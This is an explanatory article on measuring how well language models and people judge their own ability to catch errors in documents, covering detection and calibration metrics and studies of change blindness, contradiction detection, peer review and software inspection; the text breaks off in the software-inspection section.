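# How accurately language models judge their own ability to catch errors in documents

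## What it means to be right about one's own error detection

Error detection in documents means finding what is wrong in a text, such as a total that contradicts the figures above it, a clause that somebody altered, or a missing warning. Proofreaders, auditors and peer reviewers have long done this work, and many people now use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to do it. Every reviewer misses some errors, and how far a reader can rely on the review depends on whether the reviewer knows how many it misses. A reviewer that catches six errors in ten is useful if people know that figure, but hazardous if they believe it catches nine. To find out whether a model overestimates itself in this way, a researcher must measure both how many errors it catches and how many it claims to catch, and many studies measure only one.

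Suppose a company gives a model a signed contract and the draft that both sides had agreed, and asks for every difference between the two. The model lists four and ends with "no other discrepancies found". This could mean only that the model found nothing else, which is true however many differences it missed. It could also be a statement about the contract itself, in which case a fifth difference would make it false. Most readers will probably take it to mean something in between, that the model would have listed a fifth difference if there had been one. That is a claim about how reliably the model detects differences, and a single contract can't settle it. Testing it requires measuring the share of errors the model catches across many errors already known to be present.

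### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Researchers usually get such errors by planting them. They take a sound document, put errors into it on purpose and keep a record of the places. Some planted errors are insertions or alterations, which are visible on the page. Others are omissions, where something that belongs in the document is absent. The reviewer returns a list of flags, each pointing to a suspected error, and the researcher compares the list with the record. With C errors caught, M errors missed, W error-free passages wrongly flagged and Q error-free passages left alone, the comparison yields these ratios:

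- Detection rate (also called recall): errors caught, divided by errors present. D = C / (C + M)
- False alarm rate: error-free passages flagged, divided by all error-free passages. F = W / (W + Q)
- Precision: correct flags, divided by all flags. P = C / (C + W)

Detection rate and precision share a numerator and are easy to confuse, but their values can differ widely. A reviewer that raises one correct flag in a document with 20 errors has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 5%. A reviewer that flags every line has a detection rate of 100% but very low precision.

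Researchers can measure the false alarm rate for whole documents by giving the reviewer clean controls, which are versions without the planted error, and counting how often the reviewer reports an error anyway. Within a document, they can't count the opportunities for a false alarm, because a reviewer can object to any word, number or missing sentence. Radiologists have the same problem with scans. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of how readers identify abnormalities on low-dose CT scans, plots the share of abnormalities found against the average number of false markings per case, which has no upper limit. The equivalent measure for documents is the number of wrong flags per document.

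The record of planted errors may also be incomplete. If the original document already contained a mistake, flagging it looks like a false alarm. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem with trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They checked by hand the answers that an automatic comparison had marked wrong and found that some were right. Correcting these raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for one model and three for the other. They point out that a correct answer looks the same as overconfidence when the key marks it wrong.

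### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by flagging more passages, without getting better at noticing errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates sensitivity to errors from willingness to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the theory for any task in which an observer must tell two kinds of stimulus apart, from hearing a tone to inspecting goods in a factory. In a document, each passage gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty passages tend to give more evidence than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags every passage whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, relative to their spread, and the position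 of the criterion measures willingness to flag.

In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked figure, both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The "sound" curve is centred on 0 and the "faulty" curve on 2. With a criterion at 0.5, the detection rate is 93% and the false alarm rate is 31%. The table also includes a stricter and a looser criterion on the same curves, and gives the expected results of each for a document of 200 passages, 20 of them faulty.

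| Criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags raised | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 26 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 74 | 25% |
| −0.5 | 99% | 69% | 144 | 14% |

The reviewer's ability to tell faulty passages from sound ones is identical in every row. The standard measure of that ability, d′, and the measure of the criterion, c, both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

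c = −½ · [z(D) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. In the table, d′ stays at 2 while c falls from 0.5 to −1.5; a negative c means a tendency to flag. Problems with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality inspectors who find fewer faulty items later in a shift. The usual cause is a change in their willingness to report, so remedies that assume failing perception do not work.

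Language models show the same separation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward the answer "AI", while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that were almost equally accurate at deciding when to call a software tool (0.65 and 0.64), although one rarely called it and the other called it on most examples. These comparisons did not test self-assessment, but they suggest that telling a model a document is full of errors could make it flag more passages without making it better at noticing errors.

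The formula for d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. For document review, it is therefore safer to report the detection rate and the false alarms separately than to combine them into one number. A model's self-assessment also needs to cover both, because a model that forecasts only a 90% detection rate could make the forecast come true by flagging most of the document.

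### Four judgments about one's own review

A model can be asked about different aspects of its own reviewing, so it can be right about one and wrong about another.

Before checking a document, a model can predict what percentage of the errors it will find, such as 90%. Its overestimation is that prediction minus the measured detection rate, in percentage points.

As it checks a document, the model can attach a confidence to each flag, for instance 80% that the date in clause 4 is wrong. Whether that flag is correct depends only on clause 4. Over many flags, the average confidence should equal the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

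Once the list is finished, the model can make two further judgments about errors the list may have missed. One is how confident it is that no errors remain beyond those flagged. Each document provides only one outcome, so researchers need many documents to check this confidence. Of the documents that the model rates 95% likely to have no unflagged errors, about 95 in 100 should have none. (How useful this confidence is to a reader also depends on how common errors are in the first place.) The other judgment is an estimate of how many errors remain. Researchers can compare that estimate directly with the number missed, and can also convert it into a detection rate. A model that has caught 12 errors and estimates that two remain has an implied detection rate of 12 out of 14, or 86%.

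People's confidence in individual answers can also differ from their estimate of their total score. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that the question "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of what one knows. They propose asking for an estimated test score and, separately, for the certainty of that estimate. In their example, a student is convinced that she failed an exam she had passed, so her estimate is too low and she is too sure of it.

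A model's judgments about what it missed should be consistent with its estimated detection rate. If a reviewer catches each error with probability D, independently of the others, it catches all n errors in a document with probability Dⁿ. At a detection rate of 90%, that probability is 73% for three errors and 12% for 20. It is lower still if some errors are harder to catch than others and the average rate stays at 90%. A model therefore contradicts itself if it forecasts a 90% detection rate, expects about 20 errors, and then declares the document clean with 95% confidence. An evaluator can detect this contradiction without knowing how many errors the document contained. Similarly, if a model catches 12 errors at a rate of 90%, the estimated total is about 13.3, so one more error probably remains.

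### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

A single stated probability is hard to fault, because a flag that a model rates 80% likely to be right should still turn out wrong one time in five. Calibration is therefore measured over many statements. A reviewer is calibrated if about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% prove true, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on at every level.

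The crudest check is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is how Michael and colleagues define overconfidence. For flags, accuracy is the same as precision. With this measure, overconfidence in some flags can cancel underconfidence in others. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht described in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), avoids this. It sorts the statements into bins by stated probability (they used ten), finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the statements.

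ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |oₖ − eₖ|

In the formula, nₖ is the number of statements in bin k, N is the total number of statements, oₖ is the share of statements in the bin that proved true, and eₖ is their mean stated probability. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately.

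The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability attached to statement i, and yᵢ is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is again 0, and a reviewer that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Cacioli names three components of the Brier score: reliability, which measures calibration; resolution, which measures how well higher and lower confidence separate true statements from false ones; and uncertainty, which depends only on how often statements are true. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. ECE has no term for resolution, so a reviewer that gives every flag the same probability can reach a perfect ECE even if it cannot tell which of its flags are wrong.

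### Twenty errors, fifteen flags

Suppose a document contains 20 planted errors. Before reading it, the model predicts that it will catch 90% of them, or 18. It then raises 15 flags with a mean confidence of 80%. Twelve of the flags point to planted errors and three are wrong.

Precision is 12/15, or 80%, which equals the mean confidence, so on average the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident about its flags. Its detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, so the advance prediction was 30 percentage points too high.

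The mean of 80% could come about in various ways, and the two scores react to them differently.

| How the model spread its confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 flags at 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 12 correct flags at 95%, 3 wrong ones at 20% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 9 flags at 100% (6 correct), 6 flags at 50% (all correct) | 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 60% |

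With all flags at 80%, the ECE is perfect, but the confidence levels don't help a lawyer pick out the three bad flags. Spreading the confidence between 95% and 20% makes the ECE slightly worse but gives her nearly all the help she needs to find them. The last pattern has a poor ECE and gives her little help, even though its average confidence matches the flags' accuracy.

The detection rate is 60% throughout, since the model caught 12 of the 20 planted errors. If the same 15 flags came from a document with only 12 planted errors, the model would have caught all of them, and with 60 it would have caught a fifth. Precision, ECE and Brier score would be the same in both cases because they are calculated only from the flags. The eight errors the model missed never received a probability, so they don't affect these scores. Confidence in flags, however well calibrated, therefore gives no information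 about how many errors the model missed.

To learn how confident a model is that it hasn't missed errors, a researcher has to ask about the passages it didn't flag. If the model flags 15 of a document's 200 passages, it can give each of the other 185 a probability of containing an error. Those probabilities add up to the expected number of remaining errors. At 1% each, the sum is 1.85, well below the eight errors that actually remain, which shows that the model overestimated its ability to catch errors. This method doesn't cover omissions, because a missing clause has no passage for the model to rate. The researcher would have to ask about what the document should contain but doesn't.

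## People asked whether they would notice a change

Psychologists studied how people overestimate their ability to notice visual changes years before anyone asked a language model to review a document. In the 1990s, they found that people miss large changes in what they are looking at. They then described some of those changes to other people and asked whether they would have noticed them, and most said yes. The early experiments measured only what people noticed. The later ones also measured what people predicted they would notice, although the people who made the predictions were usually not the ones tested on the changes.

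### The conversation partner behind the door

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change between two views of a scene. A change normally produces a flicker of movement that draws the eye to it. If a blink, a film cut or a passing object hides the movement, observers must have attended to the right object beforehand and must compare their memory of it with what is there now.

*Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) tested whether people notice when the person they are talking to is replaced. On the Cornell University campus, an experimenter with a map asked a pedestrian the way to a nearby building. After 10 to 15 seconds, two other experimenters carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. The first experimenter changed places with one of the carriers behind the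 door, and that carrier went on asking for directions with an identical map. The two wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about 5 cm. Seven of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the swap. The others kept giving directions and were surprised when they learned of it.

All seven who noticed were students of about the experimenters' age, and those who missed the swap were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people pay less attention to individual features when they meet someone from another social group, so they repeated the experiment with 12 students and dressed the same two experimenters as construction workers. Only four students reported the swap when the experimenter asked whether they had seen anything unusual. Three more said they had seen nothing unusual but claimed to have noticed the swap when the experimenter asked about it directly.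 None of the three could accurately describe how the two experimenters differed, so Simons and Levin concluded that they had probably missed it. Counting these three would have raised the detection rate from 33% to 58%.

People can miss a change to an object even when they have seen it. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes experiments in which observers overlooked a change but could still recognise both the earlier and the later object at better than chance. They had some of the information they needed but had not compared it. A proofreader could likewise read both versions of a clause correctly and still miss the change.

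### The unnoticed gorilla

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to another task. It requires no change and no comparison with an earlier view. The best-known demonstration is a video that Simons and Christopher Chabris used in 1999. Two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, pass basketballs while viewers count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walks among the players. About half of the viewers counting the white team's passes missed the gorilla. In other versions, a woman with an umbrella walked through instead. Across all versions, 46% of 192 viewers missed the unexpected figure.

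Professional training does not remove the effect. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

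The 83% is the miss rate for something nobody had asked the radiologists to look for, not for nodules. Expertise does help with changes that bear on the expert's own subject. Simons and Ambinder mention a study in which people who knew American football spotted meaningful changes in football scenes better than people who did not. Any reviewer's detection rate for errors within the assignment may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for errors outside it.

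### Predictions of 83% and a detection rate of 11%

In 2000, Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons described changes that observers in earlier experiments had mostly missed and asked people whether they would have noticed them. The changes came from the door experiment and from short films in which something changed at a cut, such as a scarf disappearing, plates turning from red to white, or one actor replacing another. Beck, Levin and Angelone report in *Change blindness blindness* (2007) that, overall, people predicted a detection rate of 83%, while only 11% of the original observers had detected the changes. Levin and colleagues used the term "change blindness blindness" for the mistaken belief that one would notice such changes.

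The 11% average is lower than the detection rates in the two door experiments (47% and 33%) and in an earlier film by Simons and Levin, where 33% of 40 viewers noticed that a second actor had taken over the only role. Other changes that almost nobody caught must therefore have lowered the average a good deal. The size of the gap depends on which changes researchers choose to describe, and Levin and colleagues chose from experiments already known for their surprising failures. It is therefore more certain that people overestimated detection than that they did so by exactly 72 points.

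One explanation is that people may misunderstand the situation and imagine seeing the change as it happens, when movement would give it away. Levin, Drivdahl, Momen and Beck tested this in 2002 by asking about changes across long delays, in one case more than an hour. Nobody could expect to see movement across such a gap, yet the predictions were still too high. People overestimated themselves both when they saw the changes in still pictures and when they watched them in real time on video.

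The reasons people gave suggest that they misunderstood how noticing works. According to Beck and colleagues, fewer than 15% of participants mentioned memory as an important factor. Some said a change would "just pop out", and many thought they could detect a change without attending to the object. Reminding them that memory matters did not significantly lower their predictions.

### Whether people know that looking for changes helps

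Beck and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that people do not realise how much it matters whether they are looking for a change. Their first experiment used photographs of everyday settings, such as an office and a living room, with 4 to 11 objects in each. The screen showed one photograph, went white for a fifth of a second, and then showed a second photograph with one object replaced by another, such as a clock by a picture. Twenty-three students knew that changes were coming and tried to name them. Another 102 searched for a pair of spectacles, which none of the photographs contained, and learned about the change only afterwards. These students could each do only one trial, because being asked about one change would have made them look for the next.

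| Objects in the scene | Noticed by students looking for changes | Noticed by students looking for spectacles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Two more groups of 25 students made the predictions. A sentence told them which object would turn into which, and green arrows pointed to both objects. They then answered whether they would have noticed the change without this help. The group that imagined they were looking for changes said yes to 71% of them, and the group that imagined the change came unexpectedly said yes to 68%.

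For deliberate search, the prediction was about right. The predicted rate was 71%, and the students who were looking for changes caught 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For unexpected changes, the predicted rate was 68%, but only 38% of the students who had been looking for spectacles noticed, an overestimate of 30 points. Beck and colleagues report a larger gap, 83% against 38%, because they first reduced each predictor's answers to a single yes or no by majority. This tends to push any rate above one half further up, and it also raised the score of the students who were looking for changes from 78% to 91%.

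The predictors also expected changes to be harder to notice in crowded scenes, but they underestimated the effect. Each added object lowered the detection rate by about 7 percentage points among students looking for changes and by about 11 among those who were not. The predicted rates fell by only 3 and 5 points, respectively.

The predictors may not have pictured the two tasks clearly. People do know that dividing their attention makes them notice less, as *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* (2018) points out. Beck and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they gave 44 students fuller explanations and asked some of them to make predictions for both tasks, one after the other. Those students expected deliberate looking to help, by 8 points if they judged that task first and by 14 if they judged it second. A separate group that heard a full description of the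 search for spectacles still predicted 66% for unexpected changes.

The third experiment used a finer scale. Another 46 students rated how likely they were to notice each change, from 1 to 7, and at the end estimated what percentage of the 16 changes they would have caught. The ratings of single changes were not reliably different between the tasks (5.13 for deliberate search and 4.75 for unexpected changes). The overall estimates did differ, at 73% and 61%. So the same information can affect people's confidence about single changes differently from their estimate of the total.

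Beck and colleagues put the true benefit of looking for changes at 40 to 53 points, far more than the 8, 12 and 14 points people predicted. But part of that benefit came from practice, as the students looking for changes improved over their 16 trials. On their first trial they caught 56%, only 18 points more than the students looking for spectacles, which is much closer to the predictions. People seem to have known roughly how much looking would help on a first attempt, but they still overestimated how often they would notice changes, both when looking for them and when not.

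### The gap between laboratory and life

In 2007, Smilek and colleagues disputed the conclusions of Beck and colleagues. They argued that a person who misjudges an unfamiliar computer task, in which objects swap during a white flash, may still understand quite well when to monitor a busy street or shop. Beck and colleagues answered that findings from the laboratory and everyday life agree. Smilek and colleagues then reported two more experiments, in which people did realise that complex scenes call for more deliberate monitoring.

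Beck and colleagues' published numbers partly support the critics. In actual performance, the advantage of looking for changes grew by about 3.6 points with each added object. In their second experiment, the predicted advantage also grew by 3.6 points when they compared the students' first sets of predictions. They treated this as no effect because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the two groups had only 13 and 14 members. Other comparisons gave smaller values, and one went in the opposite direction. The data are too limited to show that people don't know the advantage grows with the number of objects.

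The dispute is about whether people know that looking matters more in complex scenes, so it doesn't change the main finding that people overestimate how many changes they would notice. In all three experiments, people predicted that they would notice between 61% and 71% of unexpected changes, well above the 38% measured. Beck and colleagues leave open whether people would be equally wrong about an everyday situation, though they doubt that a more realistic scenario would improve the predictions.

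### Search time and feedback

People who have just done a task can draw on that experience as well as their general beliefs about vision. *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception* (Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust, 2011) measured detection and self-assessment in the same 40 students. Each student watched a picture flicker on and off, with a grey screen in between. After some seconds, an altered version began to alternate with the original. When the student found the change, they clicked on it, then marked on a time bar when it had first appeared.

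The distance between the marked time and the real one shows how much of their own blindness the students failed to recognise. Suppose a change appears after 4 seconds and a student finds it after 14, having missed it for 10 seconds. If she marks its first appearance at 9 seconds, she admits to missing it for only 5. Loussouarn and colleagues express the part she leaves out as a share of the whole, here 50%:

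unrecognised share = (marked start − actual start) / (time found − actual start)

In the first round, the students found 71% of the changes, on average 9.8 seconds after they appeared. The unrecognised share averaged 54%, so they thought they had been missing the changes for less than half as long as they really had.

Loussouarn and colleagues then gave the students false feedback. They told one group that it had missed each change for half as long as it really had, and the other that it had missed each change for 1.5 times as long. The unrecognised share barely changed with the flattering feedback, from 51% to 52%, but fell from 40% to 23% with the discouraging feedback. In the final round, which had no feedback, the groups still differed, at 65% and 33%. Neither kind of feedback affected how many changes the students found. A reviewer's self-assessment can therefore become more or less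 accurate without any change in how well they review. The students who received discouraging feedback also overstated their own blindness in 42% of trials.

The unrecognised share also fell with search time, from 52% when the change appeared after 4 seconds to 39% when it appeared after 12 seconds. Loussouarn and colleagues conclude that people treat a long search as a sign that they are doing badly. But the formula could also produce a drop without any judgment about effort. A student who always marked a point 70% of the way through the elapsed time would get an unrecognised share of 58% for a change that appeared at 4 seconds and was visible for 10 seconds before she found it, but only 10% for one that appeared at 12 seconds and was visible for 6.

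The measure also leaves out the changes that the students never found (29% of those in the first round), because they marked a starting time only after they found a change.

### When people underestimate themselves

Older research mostly found the opposite error, with people underconfident about their perceptual judgments. Loussouarn and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and early 1990s that showed this, although the same field had found overconfidence in reasoning and memory. Beck and colleagues add that people underestimate how many pictures they can remember. General overconfidence alone therefore does not explain change blindness blindness.

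The difficulty of the task appears to matter a great deal. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, used a card trick in which the magician secretly changes all the cards on display. In a subtle version, the suits changed but the colours stayed the same, so a jack of spades became a jack of clubs. In a salient version, a mixture of black and red cards became all red. Sixty students read how both versions worked, watched the videos and estimated how many people in ten would notice each change. Eighty other students watched one version without knowing about the change. The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones.

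| Study | Change | Predicted | Measured | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues, 2000 | Changes in films and behind the door | 83% | 11% | +72 |
| Beck and colleagues | Object in a photograph, unexpected | 68% | 38% | +30 |
| Beck and colleagues | Object in a photograph, looking for changes | 71% | 78% | −7 |
| Ortega and colleagues | Cards, subtle | 41% | 22.5% | +19 |
| Ortega and colleagues | Cards, salient | 51% | 72.5% | −22 |

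People overestimated detection where it was rare and underestimated it where it was common. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it can arise without any special illusion about vision. Someone who knew nothing about these tasks and guessed 60% every time would overestimate and underestimate in the same rows. In the card experiment, the average prediction across the two versions was 46% and the average detection rate was 47.5%. Pooling the versions would make people's self-knowledge look nearly perfect, although the prediction for each version was off by about 20 points. But ignorance can't explain the 83% prediction in the first row, because someone with no idea of the answer has no reason to guess that high.

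The measured rates of noticing in the card trick may be somewhat too high. Ortega and colleagues showed the students pictures of the change before asking whether they had noticed it, and counted those who said they had. In the door experiment, three people answered yes to a similar direct question but could not describe the difference.

### When predictors and performers are different people

In every row of that table, one group of people made the predictions and another did the task. The groups were separate because asking people beforehand whether they would notice an unexpected change leads them to expect one, and after the task they already know whether they succeeded.

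Comparing groups can show that predictions are too high on average, provided the groups are alike, but it is less informative about any single person. When 83% predicted they would notice a change and the detection rate was 11%, at least 72 of every 100 predictions must have been wrong, even if everyone who would have noticed also said so. When the averages are close, the comparison reveals almost nothing about individuals. With 71% predicting they would notice and a detection rate of 78%, anywhere from 7% to 51% of predictions could be wrong, depending on whether the people who expected to notice a change were the ones who would have noticed it.

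The predictors and performers may also differ in ways that affect the result. In the card experiments, Ortega and colleagues recruited the two groups at different universities, and the predictors were 11 years older on average. More generally, predictors know what the change is. Beck and colleagues told them what would change and pointed arrows at it, and a change looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Some of the overestimation may come from this knowledge and would shrink if people had to predict how many unspecified changes they would catch. Reviewers who predict how well they will check a document are usually making this kind of prediction, because they do not yet know what the errors are.

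Having done the task also influences people's predictions, and does not always improve them. Ortega and colleagues asked students who had watched a version of the trick unprepared how many people in ten would notice its change. Those who had noticed it themselves said 5.7 on average, and those who had missed it said 3.0. Students who missed the salient change said 2.5, although more than seven in ten had noticed it. Their predictions therefore reflected whether they had noticed the change themselves more than how visible it was.

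Researchers have no clean way to compare a person's prediction about whether they would notice something unexpected with whether that same person then notices it. A language model that keeps no memory between sessions can make the prediction in one session and do the task in another.

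## People who checked documents for errors

Studies of text and code could ask the same people to search for errors and then judge how well they did, but few do. Researchers would need to warn people that a document may contain errors. That would spoil a test of unexpected changes, but reviewers normally know what to look for anyway. The studies of changed words and of peer review described here measured only what people caught. In an experiment on contradictions, readers also rated how well they had understood the text, which is an indirect self-assessment. Only the software inspectors estimated what share of the errors they had found.

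### Readers who missed a contradiction

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The students knew to look for contradictions, had seen two explained in a practice text, and worked at their own pace. When they found one, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict. After each text, they rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues call it an illusion of knowing when a reader misses the contradiction but still gives a rating of 3 or 4.

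Half of the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. The contradiction also came in two forms. In the text on politics, the second-to-last sentence describes voters' frequent swings between candidates. The last sentence then either introduces an explanation of "this stability" in voters' opinions, as if the reader already knew about it, or gives the new conclusion that confusion stabilises opinions.

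| Length of text | Contradicting information worded as | Detection rate | High ratings among those who missed it | High ratings among those who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already known | 89% | 3 of 5 | 33 of 42 |
| One paragraph | New | 68% | 7 of 15 | 24 of 32 |
| Three paragraphs | Already known | 64% | 11 of 17 | 24 of 30 |
| Three paragraphs | New | 38% | 24 of 29 | 16 of 18 |

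Overall, the students missed 66 of 188 contradictions. They rated their understanding as high after 45 of those misses (68%) and after 80% of the contradictions they caught, so a high rating was a weak sign that they had caught the contradiction. They caught 68% of the contradictions when they rated their understanding as high and 54% when they rated it as low.

The detection rate fell from 79% in short texts to 51% in long ones, but not because students became more cautious about reporting contradictions. Glenberg and colleagues checked this with control texts that contained no contradictions. Students wrongly reported one in the last two sentences of 15% of the short control texts and 19% of the long ones. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for short texts and 0.9 for long ones, so students were much worse at telling contradictory sentences from sound ones in the long texts.

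Glenberg and colleagues propose that the ratings were high because readers assume by default that they understand a text. Readers give up this assumption only when something goes wrong, such as when they meet an unfamiliar technical term. A contradiction that they miss gives no such signal, so a text with a missed error would feel much like a sound one. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) later found evidence for another cause, which is that people judge their familiarity with the general subject instead of what they learned from the text. People's judgments improved after they took a pretest that gave them feedback.

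In a pilot study with a longer text and no warning, 95% of readers were confident that they understood a passage that contradicted what they had read earlier. Interviews afterwards found that none of them had noticed the contradiction without reporting it, which suggests that they had not explained it away.

The students rated their understanding but did not estimate what share of the contradictions they had caught. A reader can understand nearly all of a text and still miss a contradiction in it. The experiment therefore shows that many readers were confident when they had missed something, but it can't measure, in percentage points, any overestimate of the share they caught.

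### Words that change between two readings

Comparing two versions of a text is a different task from finding a conflict within one. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of comparison in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* by adapting the change-blindness method to text. A person reads a short passage twice, and one word may change between readings. The first version is no longer on the screen during the second reading, so the reader has to rely on memory, unlike a reviewer with two drafts side by side.

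The experiments varied how much the context drew attention to the changed word. In a passage containing the sentence "The accountant signed the report", the earlier text might raise the question of who signed. "Accountant" is then the answer, and linguists call this narrow focus. If the question is what happened that day, the whole sentence is the answer and the focus is broad. According to the summary by Sanford, Sanford and colleagues in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, readers detected changes more readily in words under narrow focus.

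Sturt and colleagues conclude that readers do not always take in a word's full meaning, but take in more of it when the word is in focus. This would explain why closeness of meaning affects which changes they notice. Someone who remembers only that a person from finance signed the report would notice if "accountant" changed to "plumber", but not if it changed to "auditor". In a later experiment, bilingual readers saw one sentence in English and the next in French, and "flower" could change to the French for "plant", "rose" or "prince". They noticed changes to unrelated words such as "prince" more often than changes to related ones. When both sentences were in the same language, readers caught nearly all changes of every kind, so a close meaning does not hide a change in every task.

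People are also more likely to notice a false statement when the sentence puts focus on the wrong word. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people overlook that the ark was Noah's. In 1988 Brédart and Modolo found that people notice the mistake far more often when the sentence begins "It was Moses who". This seems to conflict with Glenberg and colleagues' results, because focused information is usually new and their students missed more contradictions when the information was new, but the tasks differ. Noticing a swapped word depends on how precisely the reader stored that word, whereas finding a contradiction also requires linking it to a different sentence.

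### Errors planted in research papers

Peer reviewers judge whole research papers, where an error may be in the study's design rather than in the wording of a sentence. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight (25%). Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this rate significantly.

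In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or between 29% and 33%. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

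Reviewers differed a lot in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first of the three papers. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of reporting each major error, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been more thorough than others, or more willing to report what they noticed, so a reviewer could not learn their own detection rate from the average.

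Short training helped BMJ reviewers a little. On the first paper they reviewed afterwards, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes from several studies that training may slightly improve error detection. The trained BMJ reviewers also recommended rejection more often. All three papers they reviewed contained planted errors, so without an error-free paper for comparison, it is hard to say whether training made them better at spotting errors or only more willing to object.

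Reviewers may notice errors that they don't report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had reviewed the paper with eight errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue, and if they stop, the measured detection rate is too low. But this can't explain most of the misses in Schroter and colleagues' trial, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified its biased randomisation (a flaw in how patients were assigned to treatments), compared with less than 40% of the others.

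These trials measured the errors that reviewers reported, not how many they believed they had found, so the low detection rates alone don't show that reviewers overestimated their ability to catch errors.

### Software inspectors who estimated their own detection rate

Software companies have a practical reason to ask inspectors to estimate how many defects they missed, because a second inspection is worthwhile if many remain. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich tested these estimates with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany (*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, 1999). They proposed the estimates as a low-effort alternative to calculating the number of undetected defects from the overlap between several inspectors' lists, a method explained in a later section.

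After an introduction to inspection techniques, each developer worked alone, using a checklist of 27 questions to inspect one of three modules from Bosch's software. The modules were 375 to 666 lines long. The developers who wrote them, or other experienced developers, had planted defects of the kind that usually surface in testing and that a compiler would not catch. If a developer found a real defect that had not been planted, El Emam and colleagues added it to the list and rescored everyone. This brought the totals for the three modules to 8, 10 and 11 defects. After the inspection, the developers estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

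A developer who finds six defects and believes that these are 75% of the total is implying a total of eight. El Emam and colleagues compared this implied total with the real one:

relative error = (implied total − real total) / real total

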